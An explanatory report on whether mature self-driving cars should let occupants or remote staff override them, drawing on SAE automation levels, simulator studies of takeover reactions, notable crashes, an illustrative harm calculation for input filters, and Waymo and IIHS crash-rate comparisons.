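# Human override and supervision of mature self-driving cars

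## What override and supervision mean in a self-driving car

A self-driving car has hardware and software that do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Laws and engineering standards call this equipment an automated driving system (ADS), and this report calls it the driving system. Human override means any action by which a person changes what the driving system is doing, from turning the steering wheel to pressing a stop button. Supervision means watching the system, from inside the car or remotely, to step in when it goes wrong. The case for both was clear when software drove worse than people, but it is less clear for a car that crashes less often than the person who would overrule it.

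Suppose a mature self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a two-lane street at 35 miles an hour when it swerves left across the centre line. The passenger looks up, sees an empty lane on the right and an oncoming van, grabs the wheel and pulls right. If the car swerved because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to ride out from behind a parked truck, and it had room to get back before the van arrived, the passenger's pull sends it into the cyclist. If the car swerved because a software fault made it detect an obstacle that wasn't there, and the van was too close for it to get back in time, the same pull prevents a head-on crash.

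The occupant sees the same thing and grabs the wheel both times. The first grab is a panic intervention, because the occupant acted in alarm while the driving system was handling the situation, and raised the risk of a crash. The second is a justified override, because the driving system had failed and was about to cause harm. A designer who wants to allow justified overrides and stop panic interventions needs the car to tell them apart in about the time it takes to turn the wheel.

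### Who is driving, and who has to watch

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, defines the usual vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and four of them matter for override.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must watch the road | Who handles a failure |
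|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, with help on steering and speed | The person, all the time | The person |
| 3 | The driving system | Nobody, but one person must stay ready to take over | The person, when the system prompts |
| 4 | The driving system, within set limits | Nobody in the car | The driving system |
| 5 | The driving system, wherever a person could drive | Nobody in the car | The driving system |

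Level 2 requires a person to pay attention, while higher levels do not when the system is driving. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, however much the car helps. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a feature that drives at low speed in dense highway traffic and alerts the driver in time to resume when the traffic clears or the highway is about to end. Unlike Level 4, Level 3 depends on how well people resume driving at short notice, which has to be tested by experiment.

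A level applies to whichever feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a country road and Level 4 downtown. The level describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well either performs its share. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Similarly, a driving system can have the Level 4 role and perform it badly.

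### Limits, failures and the stopped car

A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it, such as freeway traffic jams or one neighbourhood in good weather. For example, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), Tesla's two-seat robotaxi does not drive late at night, and private buyers will be able to use theirs only inside Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida.

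When a Level 4 or Level 5 system cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, gives the example of a driverless car serving a city centre that develops a fault. The car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance, without action from anyone on board. SAE's table of roles, in a copy on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, lists the events that trigger such a stop at Level 4: a failure that affects the driving, a user not answering a request to take over, or a user asking for the stop. A passenger who tells the car to end the trip, and leaves the driving system to choose how and where to stop, is asking for such a stop.

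"Minimal" is relative, because a car that stops in a live lane is stable but creates a new hazard. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) lists stopping in the middle of the road among the odd things robotaxis have done.

The larger gap is that automatic fallback covers only the failures that the driving system detects. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after several incidents in which Waymo cars entered active construction zones, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all its markets. A car that drives into a construction zone has presumably misread the scene, so it would detect no fault and would not pull over, even though a passenger could see the cones and workers. If human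 override has a place in a Level 4 car, it is mostly in cases like this.

The word "mature" needs a definition as well. A mature self-driving car is one whose driving system crashes less often than a competent human driver on the roads where it is allowed to drive. Maturity therefore belongs to a system in an operating domain, and the same software could be mature on city streets and immature on freeways. (The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses the word more loosely: NHTSA (2026) plans to update the operating permissions of the robotaxi company Zoox as its technology "matures".)

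Showing that a particular car meets the definition is harder than the companies' publicity suggests. *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose criticism Funk and O'Neil report, points out that most companies do not publish how many miles their driverless cars cover, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Raw crash counts, on the other hand, make robotaxis look less safe than they are compared with human drivers, because the companies report many minor bumps that human drivers never report. The debate about override mostly assumes that the cars are mature, but the case for leaving a person some control is stronger where the evidence of maturity is thin.

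### Who might intervene, and by what means

Even a licensed, sober adult with a wheel in front of them, the person most people picture overriding a self-driving car, may not be ready to do so. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats readiness as several things that develop at different rates. A person may be looking at the road before they understand what is happening, and neither understanding nor the wish to step in guarantees that they can steer well. In Feng's example, a car asks a driver to pause a film because of roadworks ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may only be complying with the request. Similarly, someone who grabs the wheel after a swerve may have looked at the road without yet understanding what is happening.

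A passenger in a driverless taxi can state preferences and answer questions without being, in Feng's terms, a driver available for control transfer. The passenger may be drunk, blind, nine years old or only just awake, but a brake pedal works the same way no matter who presses it.

Remote staff can give remote assistance, which is advice or permission while the driving system keeps control, or do remote driving, which means steering and braking the car from elsewhere. Zoox calls its remote staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". In a letter to the company, NHTSA described them as monitoring the cars, with an audio link to the supervision centre available at any time. Tesla has disclosed two low-speed crashes that happened while its teleoperators were controlling cars remotely, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*.

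Police and fire crews outside the car may need it to stop, move or obey a hand signal. One of the two recalls Waymo filed in November concerns intersections where a person directs traffic manually.

What all these people can do to the car falls into a few kinds.

| Intervention | What the person supplies | What the driving system keeps | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, braking and acceleration | Little or nothing | A licensed occupant of a car with controls; a remote driver |
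| Braking alone | Slowing or stopping, at a moment the person picks | Steering, if the design allows | Anyone who can reach a brake control |
| Stop request | The decision to end the trip | All the driving, including where to stop | Any passenger, including one who cannot drive |
| Advice or permission | Information, or consent to a manoeuvre | All the driving | Remote assistants; police and fire crews, if the car can take their directions |

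With the options further down the table, a frightened or mistaken person can do less damage but also has less power to rescue a car whose driving system has failed. A stop request, for example, is of little use against a head-on crash two seconds away, and it depends on the system that may be at fault.

### The two errors

An override design can block a justified override, so that the car continues into a crash the person would have prevented, or it can allow a panicked intervention that causes a crash the driving system would have avoided. A conventional steering column makes only the second error, because the road wheels always turn with the steering wheel. A car with no controls makes only the first, because the person cannot intervene.

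An input filter, which falls between these extremes, is software that accepts, softens, delays or refuses a person's steering, braking or acceleration. Its false acceptance rate is the share of panic interventions that it lets through. Making the filter stricter lowers that rate but also makes it refuse more justified overrides, unless it has better information for telling the two apart. The obvious source of that information is the car's own picture of the road, but in the phantom-obstacle version of the swerve, that picture includes an obstacle that isn't there. A filter that relied on it would refuse a correct override.

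The balance between the errors shifts as driving systems improve. In a hypothetical fleet, occupants grab the wheel in alarm 1,000 times a year, 200 times because the driving system has failed and 800 times because it did something correct but startling. If the maker cuts failures to a tenth and people startle as often as before, there are 820 grabs, of which 20 are justified, and the justified share drops from 20% to about 2.4%. A policy of obeying every grab then looks much worse than it did before the improvement. The 20 justified grabs still matter, since they might involve the worst crashes of the year.

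Many overrides belong to neither class. For example, someone who takes the wheel because the car has missed a turn is neither alarmed nor rescuing anyone. A person can also be right that the driving system has failed and still steer the wrong way, so accepting a justified override does not guarantee a good outcome.

### The cars on the road in late 2026

By mid-2026 Waymo was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in ten US cities, The Next Web reported. Its robotaxis still have a steering wheel and pedals because the company fits its equipment to existing car models. Having a wheel does not settle whether the car should obey a rider who turns it.

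Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its vehicle from scratch. The car has no steering wheel or gas pedal, its seats face each other, and it can travel in either direction without turning around. The public can ride in it in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and in November employees and their friends and families began riding in Santa Monica.

Tesla runs robotaxis both with and without driver controls. Most are modified Model Y cars with ordinary controls, but the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, has carried the public in Austin since September and reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla has also begun selling Cybercabs to invited private buyers, who will not be able to drive them, with deliveries due in December. The legal status of cars without controls is still changing,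 and NHTSA is investigating the Cybercab.

### Three positions on what to keep

Some safety advocates want cars to keep full controls because, as The Next Web summarises their argument, removing physical controls leaves fewer fallback options when a system fails. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, made a narrower complaint about Zoox, telling Funk and O'Neil that there was "no data behind the promises". Good enough data would resolve Kurdock's complaint but would not fully answer the fallback argument, because a driving system with an excellent record still fails sometimes. The weakness of the fallback argument is its unstated assumption that the person in the seat can use the controls.

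Zoox and Tesla have built cars that leave the passenger, at most, a stop request. Zoox told regulators that its vehicle has no brake pedal because the company designed it never to have a human driver, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for all such cars. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a pedal can be a hazard, because a passenger could press it by accident and override the driving system. The agency "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. The same proposal would require a brake-failure warning light visible from every seat, but no federal rule would yet settle what passengers could do about a brake fault while the car is moving.

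The remaining position is to keep the controls and limit what they can do. Its closest published support is SAE's table of roles, where a Level 4 system "may delay" a disengagement that the user requests, and disengages only once it has stopped the car safely or a driver has taken over. In the copy of the table reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a passenger may ask even a Level 5 system to disengage and then become the driver. The carmakers' Alliance is stricter about Level 4, saying that the driver "is not allowed to intervene". SAE's wording fits a dual-mode car, which either the driving system or a person can drive, much better than the Alliance's does. But SAE's table is not a design, and an engineer who takes this approach still has to decide how long a delay may last, and which inputs, from whom, should cut it short.

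## How well people intervene in an emergency

Engineers deciding how long a car may delay a person's input need to know how quickly and how well people act in an emergency. Researchers have measured both, mostly in driving simulators. In the usual experiment, a Level 3 car reaches the limit of what it can handle, sounds an alert called a takeover request, and gives the driver a set number of seconds, the time budget, to start driving. Fewer experiments use silent failures, in which the car starts to do something dangerous without warning.

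Silent failures are closer to the problem of overriding a mature self-driving car, since a Level 4 car deals with the faults it detects. But most silent-failure experiments simulate Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road. A passenger who is reading or asleep would be less prepared to intervene.

### Taking over after a warning

The broadest summary of how drivers respond when the car asks them to take over is *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles published since 2010. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which most studies detect when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which the review draws on, collected 520 cases and found an average takeover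 time of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Average takeover times are misleading because some drivers take much longer than most. In one experiment that gave drivers ten seconds to take over, the median was 3.5 seconds but some people took 6.7. Traffic also slows drivers. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Age had no clear effect in that experiment, but in another, where drivers were reading, older people took 4.33 seconds and younger people 3.61.

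Drivers who have less time to take over respond sooner but perform worse. At 120 km/h, drivers made their first input after 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds to take over, and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Liang and colleagues link shorter takeover times to overreaction and poorer control. Drivers return their hands to the wheel in about the same time whether the scene is simple or complicated, possibly because the movement is a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore can't show that the driver understands the situation.

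Researchers who tested fixed time budgets have recommended 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from those recommendations and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, a driver who has been told to take over needs between eight and nine seconds to do it well, far more than the two seconds a passenger may have if the car swerves towards an oncoming van.

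### Noticing a silent failure

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put 20 University of Leeds staff and students in a fixed simulator that showed a car steering itself round a bend at about 18 mph. Each person did 192 short trials, and in every one the car began to drift off its line. Sometimes the drift was so gentle that the car would have stayed on the road until the trial ended, and sometimes it was fast enough to take the car off the road in just over two seconds. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it.

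People took longer to respond to gentle failures than to abrupt ones. For each extra second the car would have needed to reach the road edge, drivers took over about 0.64 seconds later, which left them only about 0.36 seconds of additional margin. Mole and colleagues suggest that people react to accumulated error, so a small error over a long time can prompt the same response as a large one over a short time.

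The drivers left the road in only nine trials, but the researchers call this a best case because there was no traffic, the participants were looking ahead, and they had already experienced dozens of failures. The researchers therefore built a statistical model to estimate how other drivers would do. For a failure that would take the car off the road in two seconds, the model predicted that 1.3% of drivers would take over too late, or 4.4% if they were also doing a listening and memory task. Earlier work had found that people who don't expect a takeover need about one second more. With that second added, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on a rural bend at 60 mph and a motorway bend at 70 mph.

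In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) put 32 drivers in a moving simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf. A Level 2 feature drove them faultlessly for 8.7 kilometres along a country road. In a tight curve, the car then ran wide into the oncoming lane, as the researchers had seen real Volkswagen and Tesla systems do. One person had been steering manually. The other 31 all crossed the centre line, because they recognised the problem only when the car reached the line, and the car's warning came 0.35 seconds later. They spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the wrong lane. An oncoming car was 2.75 seconds from impact when they crossed, so a typical driver got back with less than a second to spare.

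Some people don't notice in time to intervene. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers on a simulated city route with six silent failures each. All were familiar with driver-assistance features and had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year. They failed to take over in 14.5% of the events, even though the hazard or a clue to it was visible for at least eight seconds. Failure to take over was more likely at night and when the hazard was hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Drivers who did take over had about one second less to spare when the hazard was hidden than when it was in plain view.

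### Understanding and deciding

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the car could help by showing the driver what it had detected. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around detected objects, some saw the car's planned path as a green line on the road, some saw both and some saw neither. A missing box around a pedestrian indicated that the system had failed. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their understanding of the situation highest. Those who saw both displays rated their understanding lower but trusted the system most. More trust with less understanding should make people slower to step in when they ought to. Neither display had a clear direct effect on whether people took over, but drivers who reported understanding the situation better took over more often.

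A person who understands the situation still has to choose an action. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose when the car offers advice. They first asked 315 people to rate how much they would gain or lose from outcomes such as avoiding a collision or saving time. They used these ratings to compare participants' choices in two simulator experiments, with 54 participants each, against the best choices available given how often the car's advice was right. When participants had more than about 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding every possible collision, whatever the car recommended.

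The time a passenger has to react limits what a designer can do with explanations. A message such as "cyclist ahead, moving left" might reassure a passenger who has ten seconds to think, but a passenger with two seconds would probably ignore it, even if it is correct, and do what looks safest from the seat.

### Moving hands and feet

Paula and colleagues used video of the drivers' hands and feet to time each stage of an intervention. In a second scenario, the same drivers experienced phantom braking, in which the emergency brake reacts to an obstacle that isn't in the way. A truck was close behind, and the drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

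| Stage (average time) | Steering back out of the oncoming lane | Pressing the accelerator to cancel false braking | Usual figure in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cue to the first movement | 0.37 s | 0.82 s | 0.45 s |
| Moving the hands or foot to the control | 0.44 s | 1.09 s | No hand movement needed; 0.15–0.3 s for the foot |
| Turning the wheel to its furthest point | 0.65 s | Not applicable | Depends on the manoeuvre |

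The accelerator figures come from only the seven of 32 drivers who pressed the pedal before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine didn't move their feet at all. Half of the drivers had read an information sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to cancel the braking, but they did no better than the rest. Drivers have spent years learning to brake in an emergency, and almost none have practised accelerating out of one. An override that depends on an unfamiliar action is likely to fail for the same reason, however clearly the manual describes it.

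Automation adds the hand movement in the first column to the driver's response. Of the 31 drivers who ran wide, 29 had their hands on or near their knees when the car reached the line. Paula and colleagues conclude that accident investigators should allow 1.18 to 1.74 seconds for a steering reaction when such a feature is on, instead of the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds they allow for manual driving.

### Controlling the car, and the errors of alarm

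The later people take the wheel, the more sharply they first steer. In Mole's experiment, halving the time left before the car reached the road edge raised the peak steering angle by about 80%, according to a curve fitted to the data. Much of that extra steering was necessary, because a car close to the edge has to turn more sharply, but at highway speed a large turn of the wheel can carry a car across the next lane. Mole's drivers left the road in nine trials, each time after taking over.

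People also associate alarm with braking when steering would work better, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Paula's study, 30 of the 31 drivers in the curve steered without braking, which was the right response with another car coming. But in the phantom-braking scenario, drivers who braked made a rear-end collision more likely. Liang and colleagues report a similar problem with takeovers that seem good when judged by distance from the obstacle ahead. Drivers who kept a larger margin often did so by braking abruptly, which might have endangered a following car.

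Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake is rarer but can be much worse. The driver expects the car to slow, feels it speed up, and may press harder on the same pedal. NHTSA has estimated that pedal errors cause about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States, mostly involving people who were already driving with a foot near the pedals. A passenger sitting with their legs stretched out would have to find the brake first, and the long foot movements in Paula's second scenario suggest that this search can be uncertain. One driver moved back and forth between the pedals for about two seconds before pressing the accelerator.

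How the car gives up control also affects how well people intervene. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers supervised a car that overtook other vehicles on a two-way road and, once per trial, steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, each responding to the other's force on the wheel. In the other, a light force on the wheel switched the automation's steering off, and it came back after the driver had let go for a second. Drivers reacted faster in the shared mode, with less peak force and more time to spare, because they had already been correcting the car and had less to change. Drivers who reacted more slowly also tended to report having more control, so feeling in control is a poor sign of readiness. The participants were young, came from a university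 community and could only steer, and George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary.

### Why time away from driving makes it worse

All of these stages get harder after a long spell of doing nothing. In 2017, Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that Ford engineers kept dozing off while monitoring self-driving cars on test drives. Ford tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and then put a second engineer in the car to watch the first, but the engineers still struggled to stay aware of what was happening. Raj Nair, the company's head of product development, blamed growing trust in the car, and Ford decided to leave the steering wheel and pedals out of the driverless cars it was planning for 2021.

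Later work supports Ford's account, which is history rather than an experiment. Paula's drivers took their hands off the wheel after less than nine kilometres without a mistake. George and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the loss of vigilance to underload, which means that people watching a car that drives well have too little to do. This is a particular problem for a mature car, because each safe trip gives people another reason to stop watching.

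Drivers also seem to steer less well for a while after letting the car steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) explains that a driver normally looks where the car should go and the hands follow, and that this link breaks when the car steers. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people who had been letting the car steer drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle. They strayed further sideways and had less time left before a collision.

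How much skill people lose over years of being driven is much less clear. The simulator experiments last an hour or two, and nearly all of their participants are regular drivers. Someone who has owned a mature self-driving car for a decade and hardly ever driven it would be worse at intervening than Mole's or Wang's participants, but these results don't show how much worse.

Industry executives have disagreed about whether a long warning solves the problem. In 2017 Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driving automation to carmakers, argued that 30 seconds was enough even to wake someone up. Hakan Samuelsson, then chief executive of Volvo Cars, claimed that a person doing something else needs two minutes or more to return to driving, far longer than any average in the 2019 meta-analysis. They differ partly because they are measuring different things, since a driver first steers long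 before fully understanding the traffic. The dispute doesn't matter for overrides, because a car that fails silently gives no warning.

### The 2018 Waymo crash, and takeovers that helped

On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself along a multi-lane road in Mountain View, California, with a trained test driver at the wheel. When a car in the lane to the Waymo's left began to move into its path, the test driver took control and steered into the right lane. A motorcyclist who had been behind the Waymo was moving up in that lane to overtake it. The Waymo hit the motorcycle and injured the rider.

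John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote afterwards that the company had simulated what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. According to Waymo, the driving system was already responding and would have slowed and shifted slightly within its lane, avoiding both the other car and the motorcycle. Waymo ran the simulation on its own software and had an obvious interest in the result.

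If the claim is right, this is the clearest real example of a panic intervention, made by a trained driver who was awake and watching the road. If it is wrong, the driver was right to step in but chose the wrong direction. Either way, the driver saw the threat on the left and missed the one coming up behind. The car's sensors covered both, an advantage a mature driving system keeps over a person however quickly the person reacts.

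Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, had earlier published evidence that pointed the other way. Its December 2015 report, which *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites, listed 272 occasions when a test car handed control to the driver because its detection technology had failed. Most of these were probably not near-crashes. But Google also simulated the cases in which test drivers had taken over on their own judgement, and concluded that in 13 of them the car would otherwise have hit something. A system that needed that much help was not mature. The finding about those 13 cases rests on the same kind of company simulation as the 2018 claim, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other.

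Drivers supervising immature systems have also failed to prevent crashes that an alert person probably could have prevented. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area while the backup driver was watching television on her phone (*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*). In December 2022 a car with a Level 2 feature on drove into an engineering vehicle in a lit construction zone at night. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) attributes that crash to the driver's over-reliance on the system and the lack of any warning.

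Well-documented cases of a person preventing a crash in a mature self-driving car are hard to find, partly because robotaxis carrying the public often have nobody in the driver's seat who could intervene. The scarcity of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that people would not help.

### Trained drivers, ordinary drivers and passengers

Trained drivers appear to take over fastest. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. They attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. But the people in the manufacturers' cars were presumably test drivers whose job was to expect trouble, so training and alertness could explain much of the gap. The cases of Ford's engineers, the Uber backup driver and the Waymo test driver show that training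 does not guarantee attention or a good decision.

The results for ordinary drivers are probably optimistic as well. The average age of participants was between 25 and 30 in all four silent-failure experiments, and Paula and colleagues excluded people over 55 because they react more slowly. Choosing better drivers would help only to a limited extent. In Mole's experiment, differences between one person's own trials accounted for about 61% of the variation in response, and differences between people for about 35%, so someone who reacted well on one occasion could easily react late on the next.

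There is almost no evidence on how well passengers who can't drive would intervene. Three of Mole's 20 participants had no UK driving licence, but the researchers analysed them with the rest, and the studies by Paula, Wang and George all required one. It is reasonable to assume that a child or a non-driver would do worse than the drivers in these experiments at every stage after noticing the problem. They might notice it just as well, which is an argument for giving them a way to raise the alarm without giving them control of the car.

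Simulators can't show how real fear affects drivers. The participants knew they couldn't be hurt, and most knew the car was likely to fail, because the researchers had told them or because it kept failing. Fear might speed up the first movement, make the steering wilder or make a person freeze, and these experiments can't show which is most common. A fixed simulator also doesn't produce the sideways push that would help participants notice the car drifting. Mole and colleagues accept that this may have slowed their drivers down.

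These experiments also provide little evidence about how often people step in when nothing is wrong. In nearly all of them the car really does fail, so they measure how well people carry out justified overrides. Mole and colleagues found that drivers took over before the failure had begun in 2.5% of trials, which they removed from the analysis. Their participants expected a failure every time, so the figure doesn't apply to robotaxi passengers. A designer needs the equivalent figure for those passengers to estimate how often they would use an override needlessly.

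## When allowing an override reduces total harm

To judge whether an override reduces total harm, a designer needs to know how well people intervene, how often the driving system really fails, how often it only seems to, and how bad the resulting crashes are. An override can be worth having even if it usually fails, provided the crashes it prevents are bad enough. But if people keep using an override when nothing is wrong, it can do harm even if it usually works.

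### The calculation

The comparison uses four quantities:

- f is the number of genuine failures per million miles that would end in a crash and that an occupant could notice in time.
- s is the chance that the occupant then averts the crash.
- p is the number of false alarms per million miles that lead an occupant to intervene.
- c is the chance that such an intervention causes a crash.

An override that obeys every input averts f × s crashes per million miles and causes p × c. If all the crashes are equally severe, it reduces total harm only if f × s is larger than p × c. If their severity differs, each side must first be multiplied by the average harm of its crashes.

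As an illustration, suppose f = 0.2, s = 0.3, p = 20 and c = 0.02. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo counts 850,000 miles as a lifetime of driving. Over that distance, a person in this example would panic and intervene 17 times and have about a one in six chance of encountering a genuine failure.

In this example, the override prevents 0.06 crashes per million miles and causes 0.4, so it does far more harm than good. Although people are 15 times as likely to prevent a crash in a genuine failure as to cause one in a false alarm (0.3 against 0.02), there are 100 false alarms for every failure. The override would break even only at 15 false alarms per failure.

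When a maker improves its software, the ratio of panicked to justified grabs rises. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, it rose from 4 to 40. With the values of s and c used here, an override that acted on every grab would have reduced crashes before the improvement and increased them after it.

### Adding a filter, and counting severity

Suppose an input filter passes 90% of justified overrides and 5% of panic interventions. The override then averts 0.054 crashes per million miles and causes 0.02, a net reduction of 0.034. Without the filter, panic interventions would cause 0.4 crashes per million miles, so the break-even false acceptance rate is 0.054 / 0.4, or 13.5%. A filter that passes a larger share of panic interventions is worse than having no override, even if it blocks most of them.

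An override can reduce total harm even if it causes more crashes than it prevents, as long as the crashes it prevents are sufficiently worse. That might be the case if failures send the car into oncoming traffic, while panicked occupants mostly cause low-speed bumps. The table compares each design with a car that occupants can't override, in units of one ordinary crash per million miles. All the figures are illustrative.

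| Design | Harm averted | Harm caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, equal severity | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.34 worse |
| Filter, equal severity | 0.054 | 0.02 | 0.034 better |
| No filter, averted crashes ten times as severe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 better |
| Filter, averted crashes ten times as severe | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 better |

An unfiltered override reduces total harm once the crashes it averts are about seven times as severe as the crashes that panicked overrides cause. A filter is still the better design until the averted crashes are about 63 times as severe. Beyond that point, refusing 10% of justified overrides does more harm than blocking panicked ones prevents. Someone who cares mainly about deaths, and who thinks that panicked passengers rarely kill anyone, could reasonably want no filter. But a sharp pull on the wheel can also send a car into a pedestrian or a motorcyclist,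 so a designer can't assume that the severity ratio is large.

The formula also treats the four quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. People grab a wheel within reach more often than they press a button on the ceiling, so the choice of control changes p. People who react faster may prevent more crashes but also act on more false alarms.

### Which of the inputs anyone knows

Researchers have measured something close to s, but mostly in simulators and with licensed drivers who expected trouble. No good published figures exist for p or c among passengers in mature cars. The crash records of driverless fleets are the best public evidence about f, but they give only a rough upper limit.

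Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless travel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
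|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and weights the benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison using this method, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

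The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't really crashes, then kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles.

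In the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measured different kinds of crash over different years, so they don't contradict each other, but quoting only one would make the number seem more settled than it is.

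### Objections to the comparison

Critics have questioned what the human benchmark represents, since it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and many old cars. Smith and Wansley note in *Regulating Robotaxis* that the average US vehicle is more than twelve years old, and that moving trips into newer ordinary cars could by itself bring a significant safety benefit. Some critics Infobae cites go further and argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

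This objection matters because a "mature" driving system must be safer than a competent human driver, not just the average one. Waymo has modelled a driver who is sober and looking at the hazard, but explains that it can't compute a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It has also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its system with people driving the latest cars. The published evidence makes it very likely that Waymo's system is safer than the average driver on the streets it uses. It is plausibly also safer than a careful driver in a new car, but this is less well established.

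The record also covers limited conditions. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars in the data travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the cars often run empty between rides, when there is no passenger who could be hurt or intervene. An estimate of an override's effect should therefore count only the miles with a person on board.

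Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the press that aggregate safety dashboards can be public relations that plays down unusual cases. An override would be most useful in those cases, such as when a car drives into roadworks that any passenger could see.

### What the record implies about f

Waymo's passengers don't drive, so hardly anyone is in a position to prevent a crash that the driving system is about to cause. Nearly every failure that would lead to a crash should therefore show up as one, and f can't be much higher than the crash rate. (Waymo's comparison does leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as another driver swerving into a wall to avoid it.)

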